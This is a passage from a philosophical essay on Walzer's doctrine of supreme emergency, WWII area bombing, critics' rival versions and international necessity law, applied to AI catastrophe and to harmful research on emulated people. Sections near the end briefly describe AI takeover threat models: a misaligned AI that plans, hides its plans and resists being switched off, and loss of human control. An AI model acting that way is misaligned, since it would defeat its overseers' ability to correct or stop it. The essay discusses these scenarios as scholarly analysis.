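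So it matters what the emergency was supposed to be. If it was the conquest of Britain, bombing German cities was hardly necessary, because the fighters and the navy were the main defense. Walzer seems to mean something broader, that the Nazis would stay in control of most of Europe because nobody could defeat them. That was horrifying enough, and people in the occupied countries were already living under Nazi rule. But it stretches the idea of a close danger, since a policy meant to win a war over several years can hardly be a last-minute act.

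Bellamy also denies that the emergency forced the choice on Britain. In 1918 the head of the British air staff was already recommending bombing crowded industrial areas to damage morale. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for most of the 1920s, said that its policy was to defeat the enemy nation rather than the enemy army. In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, proposed attacking an enemy's supply lines and headquarters instead. Bellamy argues that if Slessor had been dominant, the government would have had more options in 1940.

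Slessor's method would not by itself have solved the problem in 1940, because it was meant to support an army in the field and Britain no longer had one in France. Still, Bellamy is right that Britain was partly responsible for its lack of options. The same could be true of a laboratory that spent years preparing experiments on emulated people and then said it had nothing else to try. This comparison is an inference, and it doesn't settle what the laboratory should do, because the people in danger would not be responsible for the laboratory's bad planning.

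British leaders also had good reasons to doubt that the bombing would work. Churchill had written in 1917 that terrorizing civilians from the air was unlikely to make a great nation surrender, as Weapons and Warfare notes. In January 1942 he told his defense committee that he was skeptical of calculations of how bombing would win the war. On March 13, a month after the directive, he wrote that bombing was "not decisive, but better than doing nothing." Being better than nothing may be a sensible reason to choose an ordinary military operation, but it is a very weak reason for deliberately killing civilians, and it falls well short of the substantial good that Rawls demanded.

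Bombing also served as a substitute for a second front in 1942. Stalin was asking the Allies to invade western Europe, which they could not yet do, and Churchill offered him a heavier air campaign instead. If the raids kept the Soviet Union in the war, they helped to prevent a Nazi victory. This is probably the best argument for counting the spring and summer of 1942 as part of an emergency. It depends on how much difference the German fighters kept in the west to defend against the raids would have made in the east, and on whether Britain could have kept them there in some other way.

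### How the policy outlasted the danger

Part of the explanation is that bombers take years to build. Churchill asked for a devastating bomber force in July 1940, when Britain had almost no other way to strike Germany. The Survey estimated that Britain devoted 40 to 50 percent of its war production to its air forces. The planes, crews and navigation equipment arrived in large numbers from 1943 on, after the entry of the Soviet Union and the United States had changed the war. By then Britain had a huge force ready to bomb cities, and leaving it idle would have looked like a waste.

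The reasons for the bombing also kept changing. Its defenders first called it the only way to win, then a way to help the Soviet Union, then a way to prepare for the invasion of France, and later a way to shorten the war and save lives. Even in the July 1942 statement that Walzer quotes, Churchill went on to say that it would be a mistake to give up the original idea of ruthless bombing on an ever-increasing scale. Each new reason may have had some merit, but only the early ones concerned avoiding a Nazi victory. Because the raids never stopped, nobody had to justify starting them again under the new conditions.

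Harris had a large stake in the campaign. In May 1942 he warned his commanders that if the results did not improve, influential critics would destroy the bomber force and possibly the RAF as a separate service. The Canadian history calls this a wild exaggeration. But the warning helps explain why he staged the thousand-bomber raid, which showed that he could mount an impressive attack but not that such attacks would win the war. A year later he opposed using his planes to prepare for landings in Europe. Churchill remarked that Harris wanted everything concentrated on bombing Germany and would regard a large land campaign there as a disaster.

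Destruction was also much easier to measure than its effect. Churchill sent Stalin lists of the tonnage of bombs dropped on each city, and in November 1943 he received a table showing the percentage of each city destroyed, with Hamburg at 74 and Cologne at 54. These numbers rose as long as the bombing continued. They did not measure the effect on German tank production, which did not peak until December 1944.

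The original excuse for bombing cities was that crews could not hit anything smaller, so better equipment might have ended the policy. Accuracy improved, but unevenly. Of the 468 bombing photographs that analysts could place from one 1943 raid on Berlin, only five showed a position within three miles of the aiming point, according to the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*. In the second half of 1944 the RAF used better navigation to attack industrial targets successfully, but it also kept bombing cities. That autumn it flew 2,031 sorties against Cologne in three quick attacks and met almost no opposition, according to the Government of Canada.

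The British public could not object to the government aiming at civilians, because the government never openly admitted it. Walzer cites surveys showing that even in 1944 the overwhelming majority of Britons believed the raids targeted only military sites. Churchill had claimed that Londoners would vote to repay the Germans in full for what Londoners had suffered. But in a 1941 poll, only 45 percent of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in rural areas of northern England that had hardly been bombed.

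Nobody had decided in advance what would end the bombing. In June 1943 a new directive gave first priority to attacking the German fighter force and aircraft industry. Gilbert says that this ended terror bombing as such, but the Hamburg raids began about six weeks later. After Churchill complained in March 1945, the Air Staff agreed that more attacks on Germany's remaining industrial centers would bring no great or immediate advantage. This judgment concerned military usefulness, not whether an emergency still existed, and the RAF could have made it at any time.

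On April 14 British bombers attacked Potsdam, outside Berlin. Churchill asked Portal and the air minister, "What was the point of going and blowing down Potsdam?" Portal replied that the raid was meant to disrupt communications and speed up the collapse of German resistance. He added that he had already told Bomber Command to stop area bombing solely to destroy industrial districts.

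## Objections to the doctrine and rival versions

A critic can reject Walzer's view of the bombing of Germany and still accept his doctrine of supreme emergency. Primoratz calls the whole campaign an "unmitigated atrocity," yet he believes that leaders may deliberately kill civilians in an even more extreme situation. Some philosophers think nobody should have this permission, and others would grant it on quite different terms.

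### The absolute ban

Bellamy holds that killing civilians in war is never permissible, partly because he thinks Walzer makes their rights conditional. On this reading, a German family in 1940 would have lost its immunity because of what the German army was about to do, which the family could not control. Walzer would answer that the family kept its rights and Churchill overrode them, but the family would have been bombed either way. Bellamy adds that leaders learn only afterward whether such an attack has averted the disaster, so a permission that depends on success cannot guide their decision.

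The natural reply is that an absolute ban asks too much. Brian Orend (2005), in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?*, calls it unrealistic because nobody who expects a massacre will accept limits on how they fight. He also reports Walzer's view that obeying the ban would be irresponsible, since a government's first duty is to protect its citizens.

Bellamy thinks leaders can do a great deal without breaking the ban. He relies on the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm you foresee but don't intend if you are aiming at something good, the harm is not your means of achieving it, and the good outweighs it. In a supreme emergency, Bellamy would let pilots fly high enough to avoid anti-aircraft fire, even though they would miss more often and hit more houses. Commanders could send extra planes to make up for the misses, and soldiers could assume that anyone they were unsure about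 was an enemy fighter. He thinks small nuclear weapons might also be permissible against concentrations of troops.

Bellamy would still forbid burning down a city center, but his rules might allow about as many civilian deaths as Walzer's. He admits that he cannot prove otherwise, but he thinks fewer people would probably die under his rules, because attacks on cities provoke revenge attacks and the cycle is hard to stop.

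Bellamy also believes that killing civilians doesn't work, because bombing a city does nothing to the enemy's army, and he finds it hard to recall a war that anyone won by killing civilians. If he is right, absolutists never have to choose between their principle and their country. But this is a claim about military strategy, and it may have no equivalent outside war. An absolutist still has to defend the ban in cases where breaking it would work.

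Double effect would do little to justify a laboratory's harmful research on emulations. When engineers make Emma afraid so that she stops having unwanted thoughts, her fear is part of the method. An absolutist who extended the ban from killing to other serious wrongs could accept some research that hurt emulated people as a side effect, but would have to reject most of what OpenMind does. This is an inference, since Bellamy discusses only war.

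### Deaths that leaders foresee

Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks Walzer is wrong to limit supreme emergencies to cases of intentional killing. He argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people.

If bombing a munitions factory will kill about thirty people who live nearby, Walzer asks that the raid be proportionate and that the crew accept some risk to reduce the deaths. Neu argues that the leaders who order such a raid are in the same moral position as leaders who deliberately bomb civilians to save their country. He takes no position on whether war can be justified, and claims only that if there are supreme emergencies of Walzer's kind, every situation in which a country may justifiably wage war must be one.

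Walzer could answer that the two raids have different aims. If the thirty neighbors were away, the raid on the factory would still succeed and the pilot would be relieved. A raid meant to break morale by killing people would fail if everyone had left town. This difference is real, but it is hard to believe it could justify treating thirty foreseen deaths as routine and thirty intended ones as a crime.

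Neu's argument could also make the exception apply more often. Most people who accept Walzer's doctrine do so because they expect leaders to use it once in a century, and they might reconsider if every justified war involved it. Applied to emulations, the argument probably implies that a laboratory could not escape blame by calling its subjects' suffering a side effect.

### Why only states?

Walzer long denied that terrorists outside government could ever justify killing civilians. He argued that they had other ways to be heard in a democracy and that terrorism was bound to fail against a totalitarian state. The philosopher C.A.J. Coady pointed out that Nazi Germany was a totalitarian state and that Walzer had allowed Britain to bomb its civilians. As Primoratz reports, Coady asked why an insurgent group that speaks for a people should not have the same permission. He then asked the same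 about huge corporations on which many people's livelihoods depend, and about individuals in desperate situations. Each addition makes the exception less rare, and Coady thinks its rarity makes it persuasive. He concluded that nobody should be allowed to use the exception.

In *The supreme emergency exception*, Nathanson (2010) finds a related inconsistency. Walzer defines terrorism as the random killing of civilians for a political goal, and the early British raids fit that definition. So Walzer cannot consistently condemn all terrorism and defend the raids.

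Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, accepts the conclusion that Coady wanted to avoid. She argues that a group facing genocide or ethnic cleansing may use terrorism against innocent people if it has run out of other options, including asking the international community for help, if the violence is proportionate, and if it publicly declares what it intends to do. Proportionality rules out, for example, preventing your own people's expulsion by expelling another people. She thinks a group that meets all three conditions is morally required to act, but she expects that terrorists would very rarely meet them.

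Walzer later added a note to an old essay allowing that terrorism might be justified against genocidal oppression, though he thought no recent terrorist campaign had faced such oppression. In 2006 he imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s, and said he could see himself excusing them if the attacks had been likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews, which they would not have been. These concessions remove most of the doctrine's bias toward states, because they depend on whether a people is in danger, not on who fights for it.

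Individuals are harder to exclude from the doctrine. Toner (2005), in *Just war and the supreme emergency exemption*, argues that if threatened communities may kill the innocent, threatened individuals may do so too. He considers this a serious objection to the doctrine, but not a decisive one. Primoratz replies that mass murder is much worse than a single murder, and he repeats Walzer's point about a way of life passed down the generations. That is a fair reason to treat a people differently from one person, but it doesn't extend the exemption to a corporation. An AI company that invoked the doctrine would have to claim that it was acting for everyone, and people could reasonably ask who had authorized it to do so.

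### The death of a community

Communities can also end without moral catastrophe. The Republic of Venice disappeared in 1797, and its former citizens went on raising children and keeping promises. One critic of Walzer uses this kind of point to question whether a community's survival is the right thing to protect by such extreme means.

The critic's counterexample is a threatened community of, say, 50,000 people that can save itself only by an act that would kill 200,000 people, including some of its own members. The deaths are so widely scattered that no community comes close to extinction. If the survival of communities is what counts, the act seems worthwhile because every way of life continues, yet it still seems monstrous.

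Walzer could appeal to his rule against causing a worse disaster, but he would then need to say when scattered deaths are worse than the end of a people. The only loss he clearly ranks as greater is the destruction of humanity. His theory works best when saving the community also saves the most lives, and in those cases the special value of communities adds very little to the justification.

A similar problem arises when the victims all belong to the enemy. Benbaji discusses an objection by the philosopher Daniel Statman. Statman says that most people who accept the exception would let a tiny community defend itself even by killing more innocent people than it saved. If so, they can't simply be trying to minimize deaths. Statman suggests that they are thinking of self-defense, since you may kill ten murderers to save yourself. But he rejects this justification too, because a German child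 or street cleaner was not responsible for the Nazi threat.

Benbaji tries to defend the idea of the lesser evil. In his view, murders are worse when the killers believe their victims have no moral worth and think they are doing good by killing them. He calls such murders dehumanizing. Preventing them could justify causing more deaths that involve no such contempt. So exterminating a small, decent community might be worse than killing two million innocent people in the state that attacks it.

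This may explain why the Holocaust seems worse than its death toll alone would suggest. But it is a lot to ask of the two million, who have done nothing wrong and whose deaths are just as final. Benbaji also changes what the exception protects. He locates the evil in how the killers regard their victims, so his argument would provide no extra justification for saving a community about to die in a flood.

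### Vagueness and abuse

In an earlier article that Primoratz discusses, Nathanson finds two definitions of supreme emergency in Walzer. One is a threat to "everything decent in our lives," and the other is the enslavement or extermination of a nation. The first could fit almost any frightening enemy. Many Americans felt they faced such a threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Nathanson says Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt the same about the United States. The second is much clearer, but he thinks Britain did not face such a threat early in the war.

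Orend also questions how to apply the doctrine's conditions in practice. Does imminent defeat mean defeat within weeks, days or hours? Does defeat mean losing a major battle or the total collapse of the armed forces? Must a widespread massacre threaten 5 percent of the population, or 50? People also overestimate danger in wartime, and even well-funded intelligence agencies make bad mistakes, as American agencies did about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

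Bellamy illustrates how the doctrine could go wrong with the example of Serb forces in the 1990s, who could have said they had to override the rights of civilians in Bosnia or Kosovo because defeat there would bring the massacre and expulsion of Serbs. He does not find this argument plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it. Waldron likewise considers what follows if our enemies may use the idea on the same terms as we do.

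Orend replies that claiming a justification is different from having one. A country has to support its claim with evidence outsiders can accept. He points out that freedom, equality and democracy are also hard to define, yet nobody wants to give them up. Genocides such as those of the Armenians and the Rwandan Tutsis show that whole peoples do face destruction.

The philosopher Martin Cook argues against the exception by citing the legal saying that hard cases make bad law. Schwenkenbecher agrees that people will misuse the exception, but thinks that strict conditions would limit the damage. Primoratz argues that worries about misuse lose their force as the harm from obeying the rule grows. It would be hard to tell a people about to be exterminated that it must not save itself because someone else might later do the same without good reason.

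These replies convincingly defend the idea that some claims of supreme emergency are genuine. They do less to solve the problem of who should judge, because the people making the decision are usually frightened and often have an interest in the answer. The same would be true of AI researchers. Many of them sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone, so a laboratory could misuse the doctrine without lying.

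### Lund's defense of Walzer

Critics often accuse Walzer of contradicting what he says elsewhere about utilitarianism, terrorism and realism. Realists in this debate think a state may do whatever it must when its survival is at stake. Walzer differs from them because he thinks the rules still bind leaders who override them. Bellamy accepts the distinction but doubts it makes any difference in practice.

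In *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Colaner thinks the contradiction does real harm. He worries about people who say that "war is hell" and that the side with a just cause may therefore do anything to win. When Walzer admits that the rules can be overridden in the worst cases, he seems to agree with them. Colaner would rather have the ordinary rules cover the hard cases, through a principle that a country must always use the least force that will achieve victory.

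Lund defends Walzer against all three charges of inconsistency. He argues that the exception fits Walzer's pluralism about the foundations of ethics, the view that morality has more than one source and that its demands can conflict. Lund also points to Walzer's doubts that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions.

If Lund is right, the tension in the doctrine reflects a tension in morality, and a neater theory might leave something out. But a pluralist could just as easily decide that the rights of the innocent should take priority.

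Schwenkenbecher offers a simpler way to avoid the contradiction. She suggests that killing an innocent person always counts heavily against an act, but extreme consequences can count more. Philosophers call views of this kind threshold deontology.

### Primoratz's stricter version

Primoratz keeps the structure of Walzer's doctrine but allows far fewer cases. He finds four kinds of danger in Walzer's writing:

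1. a threat to morality itself
2. the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, as in Nazi Europe
3. the extermination or enslavement of a single people
4. a threat to the survival and freedom of a political community.

He rejects the last because it could mean only that a state loses its independence. Some states don't deserve to survive, and he thinks even the end of a good one would not justify mass killing. He also leaves out enslavement, because enslaved people can still hope for freedom, whereas extermination is irreversible.

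This leaves extermination. Primoratz adds ethnic cleansing, the violent removal of a people from its land. He thinks a people needs a homeland to keep its way of life, so driving it out can end that way of life almost as surely as killing everyone. He calls both dangers moral disasters. Since they threaten peoples rather than states, a stateless people can invoke the exception too.

His other change is to demand much better evidence. He objects that Walzer, in his wager, takes the evil of the threat seriously but not the evil of the remedy. Leaders need very strong reasons to believe both that the attack will avert the disaster and that nothing else will. Leaders who lack such reasons must not attack, even if their people are about to die.

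Primoratz describes the deliberate killing of civilians as "almost absolutely wrong," and it is hard to think of a historical case that would pass his test. One could object that this makes the exception useless, since people facing extermination rarely have strong evidence. But someone has to bear the risk of a mistake, and it seems fair that this risk should not fall on people who did nothing to cause the danger. The example of the scattered deaths is still an objection to his version, because he too gives special weight to the survival of a people.

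### Damage to morality itself

Walzer sometimes writes as if morality were in danger as well as people. Toner identifies a version of the exception that takes this literally and lets leaders set aside a moral rule when obeying it would tend to destroy morality as an institution. He thinks this is probably the best reading of Walzer, though he himself opposes the exception.

The idea has some appeal. People learn and keep moral rules in families, schools and courts, so it could make sense to suspend one rule temporarily if that were the only way to save the setting that all the other rules depend on. The idea would also explain why ordinary defeats don't count as supreme emergencies, however many people die in them. But it fits Walzer's view badly in one respect, since he insists that the rule stays in force and that a leader who breaks it is guilty.

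The end of morality is also hard to describe. Primoratz finds the idea unintelligible, because he thinks that wherever there are people, they will think about right and wrong. He points to evidence that both inmates and guards did so even in Nazi and Soviet camps. If he is right, little short of human extinction would reach the threshold. Anyone who relied on this version would also have to consider that a society used to tormenting captive minds for good causes might damage the morality it was trying to save.

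### When every option is wrong

Orend calls a supreme emergency a moral tragedy, in which leaders have no right to kill civilians but also no acceptable alternative. If they bomb civilians, they commit murder, and if they refuse, they fail to protect their own people from murder.

Orend compares it to a case much like that of the person fleeing the gunman, in which the victim of an attack uses a bystander as a shield. He agrees that this is wrong, but thinks we might excuse the act, without calling it right, if the victim was so terrified that instinct took over. Orend thinks a country facing massacre will also do whatever it can to survive. He would spare its leaders trials and public shaming afterward, but they would owe everyone a full account of what they did and why.

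Since people will fight for their lives whatever philosophers say, Orend gives them five rules, which he presents as practical advice:

1. **Last resort.** Try everything that the ordinary rules of war allow first, such as conscription or retreating to put some distance between your people and the invader.
2. **Publicity.** Announce what you intend to do, which may make the aggressor hesitate.
3. **Appeal to the international community.** Call for help, as you would shout for the police, but don't count on getting it.
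4. **Right intention.** Act in order to survive, and not out of revenge or a wish to take others down with you.
5. **Reasonable probability of success.** Ask whether the measure will really help, how the enemy will respond, and whether you could withstand that response.

Orend regards the fifth rule as vital. If an army is about to destroy you, he asks, how will killing civilians stop it?

Primoratz thinks the comparison with a terrified individual fails. Governments decide on bombing campaigns in committees, after weighing the alternatives, and colleagues would remove a minister who behaved like a terrified animal. Churchill and his advisers were calm enough to be responsible for what they chose. This objection is even stronger against a research program, which takes years of planning and budgeting.

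Schwenkenbecher also objects that if both options are equally wrong, a leader who refuses to kill civilians does no worse than one who agrees, yet all of Orend's advice is for the leader who agrees. Walzer similarly replied that leaders have a moral duty to act prudently for the people they represent, so prudence can still give them a duty to do wrong.

One critic argues that the five rules also look more like moral principles than practical advice. The rule of last resort only helps you avoid a tragedy, because you are not yet in one if you still have an acceptable option. Secrecy often works better than publicity. For example, people might flee a quarantine if officials announced it in advance. A quiet deal with a powerful neighbor might achieve more than an appeal to the whole world.

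The rule about success is the clearest example. Suppose you will certainly die if you do nothing, and the only alternative has a one percent chance of working. If you care only about survival, you should try it. The reason to hold back is moral, because trying would do terrible things to other people for very little chance of a benefit. The critic concludes that only right intention works as advice about survival. The other four are sensible as moral principles, but they mostly tell us to weigh costs and benefits.

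This is a bigger problem for Orend's theory than for his rules, several of which Schwenkenbecher openly treats as moral conditions. She keeps last resort and publicity, counts the appeal for help as part of last resort and the chance of success as part of proportionality, and drops right intention as unnecessary.

Parkin applies the idea of tragedy to war in general. He argues that waging war to prevent a great disaster is unjustifiable, and so is failing to prevent the disaster. Abal argues against this form of pacifism. Whatever its merits, a theory on which every choice is wrong doesn't give leaders what they most need in an emergency, which is a moral reason to prefer one choice to another.

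### What each version demands

The versions differ both in what someone must show before acting and in how others should judge the act afterward.

| Version | What danger is bad enough | What else the person must show | How to judge the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | A close threat to a community's survival and deepest values | The act is necessary, no other means remain, and it will not cause a worse disaster | Permitted, but the leader is guilty of a wrong |
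| Rawls | A threat to civilized life and constitutional democracy | A well-ordered society is acting, and the act will do substantial good | Justified, though torturing prisoners of war stays forbidden |
| Primoratz | The extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land | Very strong reasons to believe that the act will work and nothing else will | Justified, with regret for the victims |
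| Schwenkenbecher | Genocide, enslavement or ethnic cleansing | Last resort, proportionality and a public declaration | Justified, and even required |
| Toner's reading of Walzer | Damage that would tend to destroy morality as an institution | Obeying the rule would lead to that damage | Permitted while the rule is suspended |
| Orend | Military collapse followed by widespread massacre or enslavement | The five rules | Always wrong, but excusable, with a full public account afterward |
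| Bellamy | None | Nothing could justify deliberately killing civilians, though foreseen deaths may be proportionate | Always wrong |

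## Whether an AI catastrophe is the right kind of danger

Walzer counts a danger as a supreme emergency only if it is close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. People who worry about AI use "catastrophe" for several outcomes, some of which meet the second condition much better than others. Walzer doesn't discuss AI, so any verdict on these outcomes is an inference from what he wrote about war.

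### Extinction, lost control, mass death and upheaval

Human extinction is the AI catastrophe that most clearly counts as the right kind of danger for a supreme emergency. Walzer writes that a threat to our community confronts us with a loss greater than any we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself." If preventing the destruction of one community can justify overriding the rights of innocent people, preventing human extinction should be able to as well.

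*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris 2021) sets out the usual argument that AI could cause extinction. Someone may build a system so capable that people cannot control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so those goals may conflict with ours. Systems with different goals would probably still seek some of the same means to achieve them, such as making themselves more intelligent, and may harm us in the process. Vold and Harris think AI is more likely to cause extinction indirectly than by killing everyone outright. For example, a disaster might ruin much of what people need to live, and the survivors might die out over the following years. Leaders facing such a disaster might therefore not know whether it threatened everyone or only a great many people.

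Philosophers disagree about why extinction would be bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in that process. On further-loss views, it is also bad that nobody exists afterward, perhaps because nobody can finish what earlier generations began. Derek Parfit thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people. Torres thinks the difference is only one of degree.

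Walzer's test doesn't depend on who is right, because he counts the massacre of a single people as horrifying enough to meet it. The dispute matters more for a gentle extinction, such as one in which people slowly stop having children because they prefer the company of machines. On an equivalence view, this need not be bad. Walzer might regret it, since he cares about ways of life passing down the generations, but it is hard to see how preventing it could entitle anyone to torment an innocent person.

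A permanent loss of human control is harder to judge because it could leave people in very different conditions. AI systems might enslave everyone, or they might keep people comfortable while making every important decision themselves. Walzer counts enslavement among the horrors that can create a supreme emergency. The comfortable version is more like a case he leaves unclear, in which a people survives but loses its independence. Rawls would have a stronger reason to count it as a supreme emergency, because constitutional democracy would end everywhere. Primoratz leaves out enslavement because enslaved people can still hope for freedom, but that reason would not apply if the loss of control were permanent.

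Walzer's approach has trouble with mass death that destroys no community. If someone used an AI system to design a disease that killed one in ten people in every country, about 800 million people would die, but every nation would survive. On a strict reading of Walzer, no community would have ended. The massacre of a nation of 100,000 would therefore count as a supreme emergency while these 800 million deaths might not, which is very hard to accept. A defender could reply that the number of deaths makes this an emergency, but Walzer avoids basing the permission on numbers.

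Economic upheaval is not a supreme emergency. If AI put most people out of work, they would still be alive and could still vote, protest and change the tax laws. Some ways of life might disappear, but that happens in most centuries, and if that were enough, almost every generation could claim a supreme emergency.

### When nobody intends the harm

The standard examples of supreme emergency all have an enemy. Daniel Statman, the philosopher who raised the self-defense problem that Benbaji discusses, finds three features in the situations to which people usually apply the doctrine:

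1. The danger threatens a particular community, rather than just a large number of unrelated people.
2. Someone hostile is causing the danger.
3. The people whose rights leaders override belong to the side that poses the threat.

Extinction caused by AI would threaten every community. But it might happen without anyone hostile causing it, and emulated people in a laboratory would not belong to a side that poses a threat.

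The critic who devised the example of the scattered deaths also asks whether the doctrine applies when there is no enemy. In a thought experiment called the Flu Bug Hatchery, poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that flu viruses mutate easily and cause an epidemic every year. Now there is compelling evidence that an unusually contagious and deadly virus is emerging among them. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. If nobody acts, a pandemic will kill huge numbers of people and nearly wipe out our own community. The only way to stop it is to do something to the farmers that we would normally forbid, such as isolating them or force-feeding them drugs with gruesome and sometimes fatal side effects.

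The farmers are dangerous, but they are innocent and wish nobody harm. The example has historical parallels, since authorities have responded to yellow fever and plague with forced removals and harsh punishments for breaking sanitation rules. Several countries' constitutions also allow exceptional measures in a crisis that no enemy caused.

Walzer's definition seems to cover an AI catastrophe. It requires only that a community's survival and deepest values be in imminent danger, and a flood, an asteroid or a disease can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. The critic therefore concludes that a version of the doctrine can probably cover *non-antagonistic threats*, dangers that no one intends. Orend's version covers them more easily because it rests on the urge to survive, which people feel whatever the threat.

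But the critic doubts that Walzer's doctrine is right even for emergencies that involve an enemy. Walzer thinks a real emergency overwhelms leaders, so they can't help judging by consequences. He may be assuming that people have no duty to do what they can't do. But whether leaders can resist judging this way is a question about psychology, and some may be able to.

The threat of extinction also weakens Walzer's one limit on what leaders may do, that they must not cause an even worse disaster. Hardly anything could be worse than the destruction of humanity, so the limit would rule out very little. One exception might be a suffering risk, which Vold and Harris describe as suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. A laboratory that ran enough copies of someone like Emma could conceivably cause that. It is also hard to be sure in advance that a remedy is safe. The scientists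 who built the atomic bomb seriously considered whether it might set off a chain reaction throughout the atmosphere, and they had to trust their calculations that it would not.

Some people defend emergency measures by arguing that disasters destroy morality as well as lives. The philosopher Tom Sorell writes of a "moral black hole" that opens up when everyday rules break down. Sandin and Wester (2009), in *The moral black hole*, compare this idea with the evidence on natural disasters. They report that people typically don't panic or become unusually selfish, and that looting and price gouging are rare. They think that appealing to the mere possibility of moral collapse runs into the same problems as Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. An AI disaster might affect people differently from an earthquake, but anyone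 who relies on that difference needs evidence for it.

### Is a misaligned AI an enemy?

People who create dangers can differ in how much blame they deserve. A terrorist who releases a virus intends the harm. A laboratory that carelessly lets one escape does not intend the harm but is still to blame, and the farmers in the Flu Bug Hatchery are not to blame at all. The critic who draws these distinctions admits that they can be unclear. For instance, it is hard to say whether hurricanes are still natural if climate change makes them more common.

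Vold and Harris sort the risks from AI in a partly similar way. A dictator or terrorist who uses AI as a weapon is an ordinary human enemy. If a system behaves in ways its makers never intended, the result is an accident. They also describe structural risks, in which AI changes the political or military situation and makes a disaster more likely. For example, an arms race could end in a war that none of the governments wanted.

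A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted, is hard to classify as either an accident or an enemy attack. Any harm it does is an accident from its makers' point of view, but it might also make plans, hide them and resist being switched off, as an enemy would. Vold and Harris complain that films have misled people by showing conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity, when the usual worry is about a powerful system that is indifferent to human values. Hatred isn't needed in a scenario that Torres describes without endorsing, where a superintelligence kills everyone over the course of a week and then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own goals.

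An AI's attitude toward its victims hardly matters if the only aim is to stop it. The attitude matters more on Benbaji's view, which gives special weight to preventing murders by people who think their victims have no moral worth. An indifferent AI would be more like a flood than like such a murderer, so Benbaji's argument would add nothing to the ordinary reasons for saving lives. Even if the AI counts as an enemy, it has no civilian population whose suffering could weaken it.

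In many cases, an AI catastrophe would probably be best described as a culpable accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its signatories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the warnings of the experts who signed, many of whom were independent of the industry. If one of those three companies caused the catastrophe, it could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

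### A danger its makers could stop

Under international law, a state cannot use an emergency it helped to create as an excuse for breaking an obligation. This rule is in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, adopted in 2001. A state may plead necessity only if breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation or of the international community. It may not plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes the plea or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity."

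In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the oil, and no country protested. Although Britain gave no legal justification, the Commission treats the case as an example of necessity.

Hungary had less success with the plea. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, but it later abandoned the work, saying that the project endangered the environment. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity could be a defense but ruled against Hungary, partly because it had "helped, by act or omission" to bring the situation about. Diamond (2021) explains in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* that the Court thought Hungary had known the environmental risks when it signed the treaty. Hungary had also sped up the work shortly before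 abandoning it.

An AI company that pleaded necessity would be in a position much like Hungary's, since it would have known about the danger and kept building. This is only an analogy, because Article 25 applies to states.

It is less clear how much a state has to contribute before it loses the plea. The Commission says that the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral," but tribunals have applied this inconsistently. After Argentina's economic crisis around 2001, foreign investors brought claims against it, and Argentina pleaded necessity. One tribunal asked whether Argentina must have known that its policies would lead to such a crisis, and found in its favor on this point. Another thought that intention was irrelevant and held years of poor budgeting against Argentina. A committee reviewing a third case noted that the rule, read literally,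 would deny the plea to any state that had contributed at all, however slightly and blamelessly.

Diamond argues that hardly any state could meet this condition in a pandemic, because preparation takes years and a tribunal could count almost any failure to prepare as a contribution. The same might be true of AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a positive obligation to regulate AI. If that is right, a government that let its companies build dangerous systems may have contributed by failing to regulate them, and few countries with a large AI industry could use the plea.

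The legal status of Article 25 is also disputed. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, points out that the Court called the rule customary law while citing only the Commission's draft, and that the Commission then cited the Court. Sloane also warns that necessity is notoriously easy to abuse, at a time when states fear more kinds of catastrophe than before. The Commission's example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which Bethmann Hollweg defended with the plea that Walzer rejects.

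Article 26 could be a bigger obstacle to harmful emulation research. Under it, necessity can never excuse a breach of certain fundamental norms, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. States adopted those bans to protect human beings. If the bans also protected emulated people, a government could not plead necessity to excuse much of what OpenMind does to Emma, even if the government had done nothing to cause the danger.

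### Developers and bystanders

A company that is building dangerous AI can reduce the danger by stopping, which weakens any claim that it has to harm innocent people. Churchill could not have ended the German threat by stopping something Britain was doing. The company might reply that its rivals would continue without it, and this may well be true. But it would then have to explain why it was adding to the danger while looking for a way to avert it.

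A university in a country with no AI industry would have a better claim. It did not build the dangerous systems and cannot order anyone else to stop, so it would not be harming innocent people to avert a danger created by its own recklessness. It would still have to meet every other condition for harming them.

There is a similar debate about geoengineering, or deliberately altering the global climate. *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (Gardiner 2010) examines an argument for researching how to spray sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight. The argument's defenders admit that cutting emissions would be by far the best policy and that spraying is morally troubling. But they argue that because countries have made little progress on emissions, the world might have to choose between spraying and a climate catastrophe in 40 years or more.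 Spraying would then be the lesser evil, but it would be available only if scientists had started serious research in time. The emergency argument for harmful emulation research is similar, with AI development in place of emissions.

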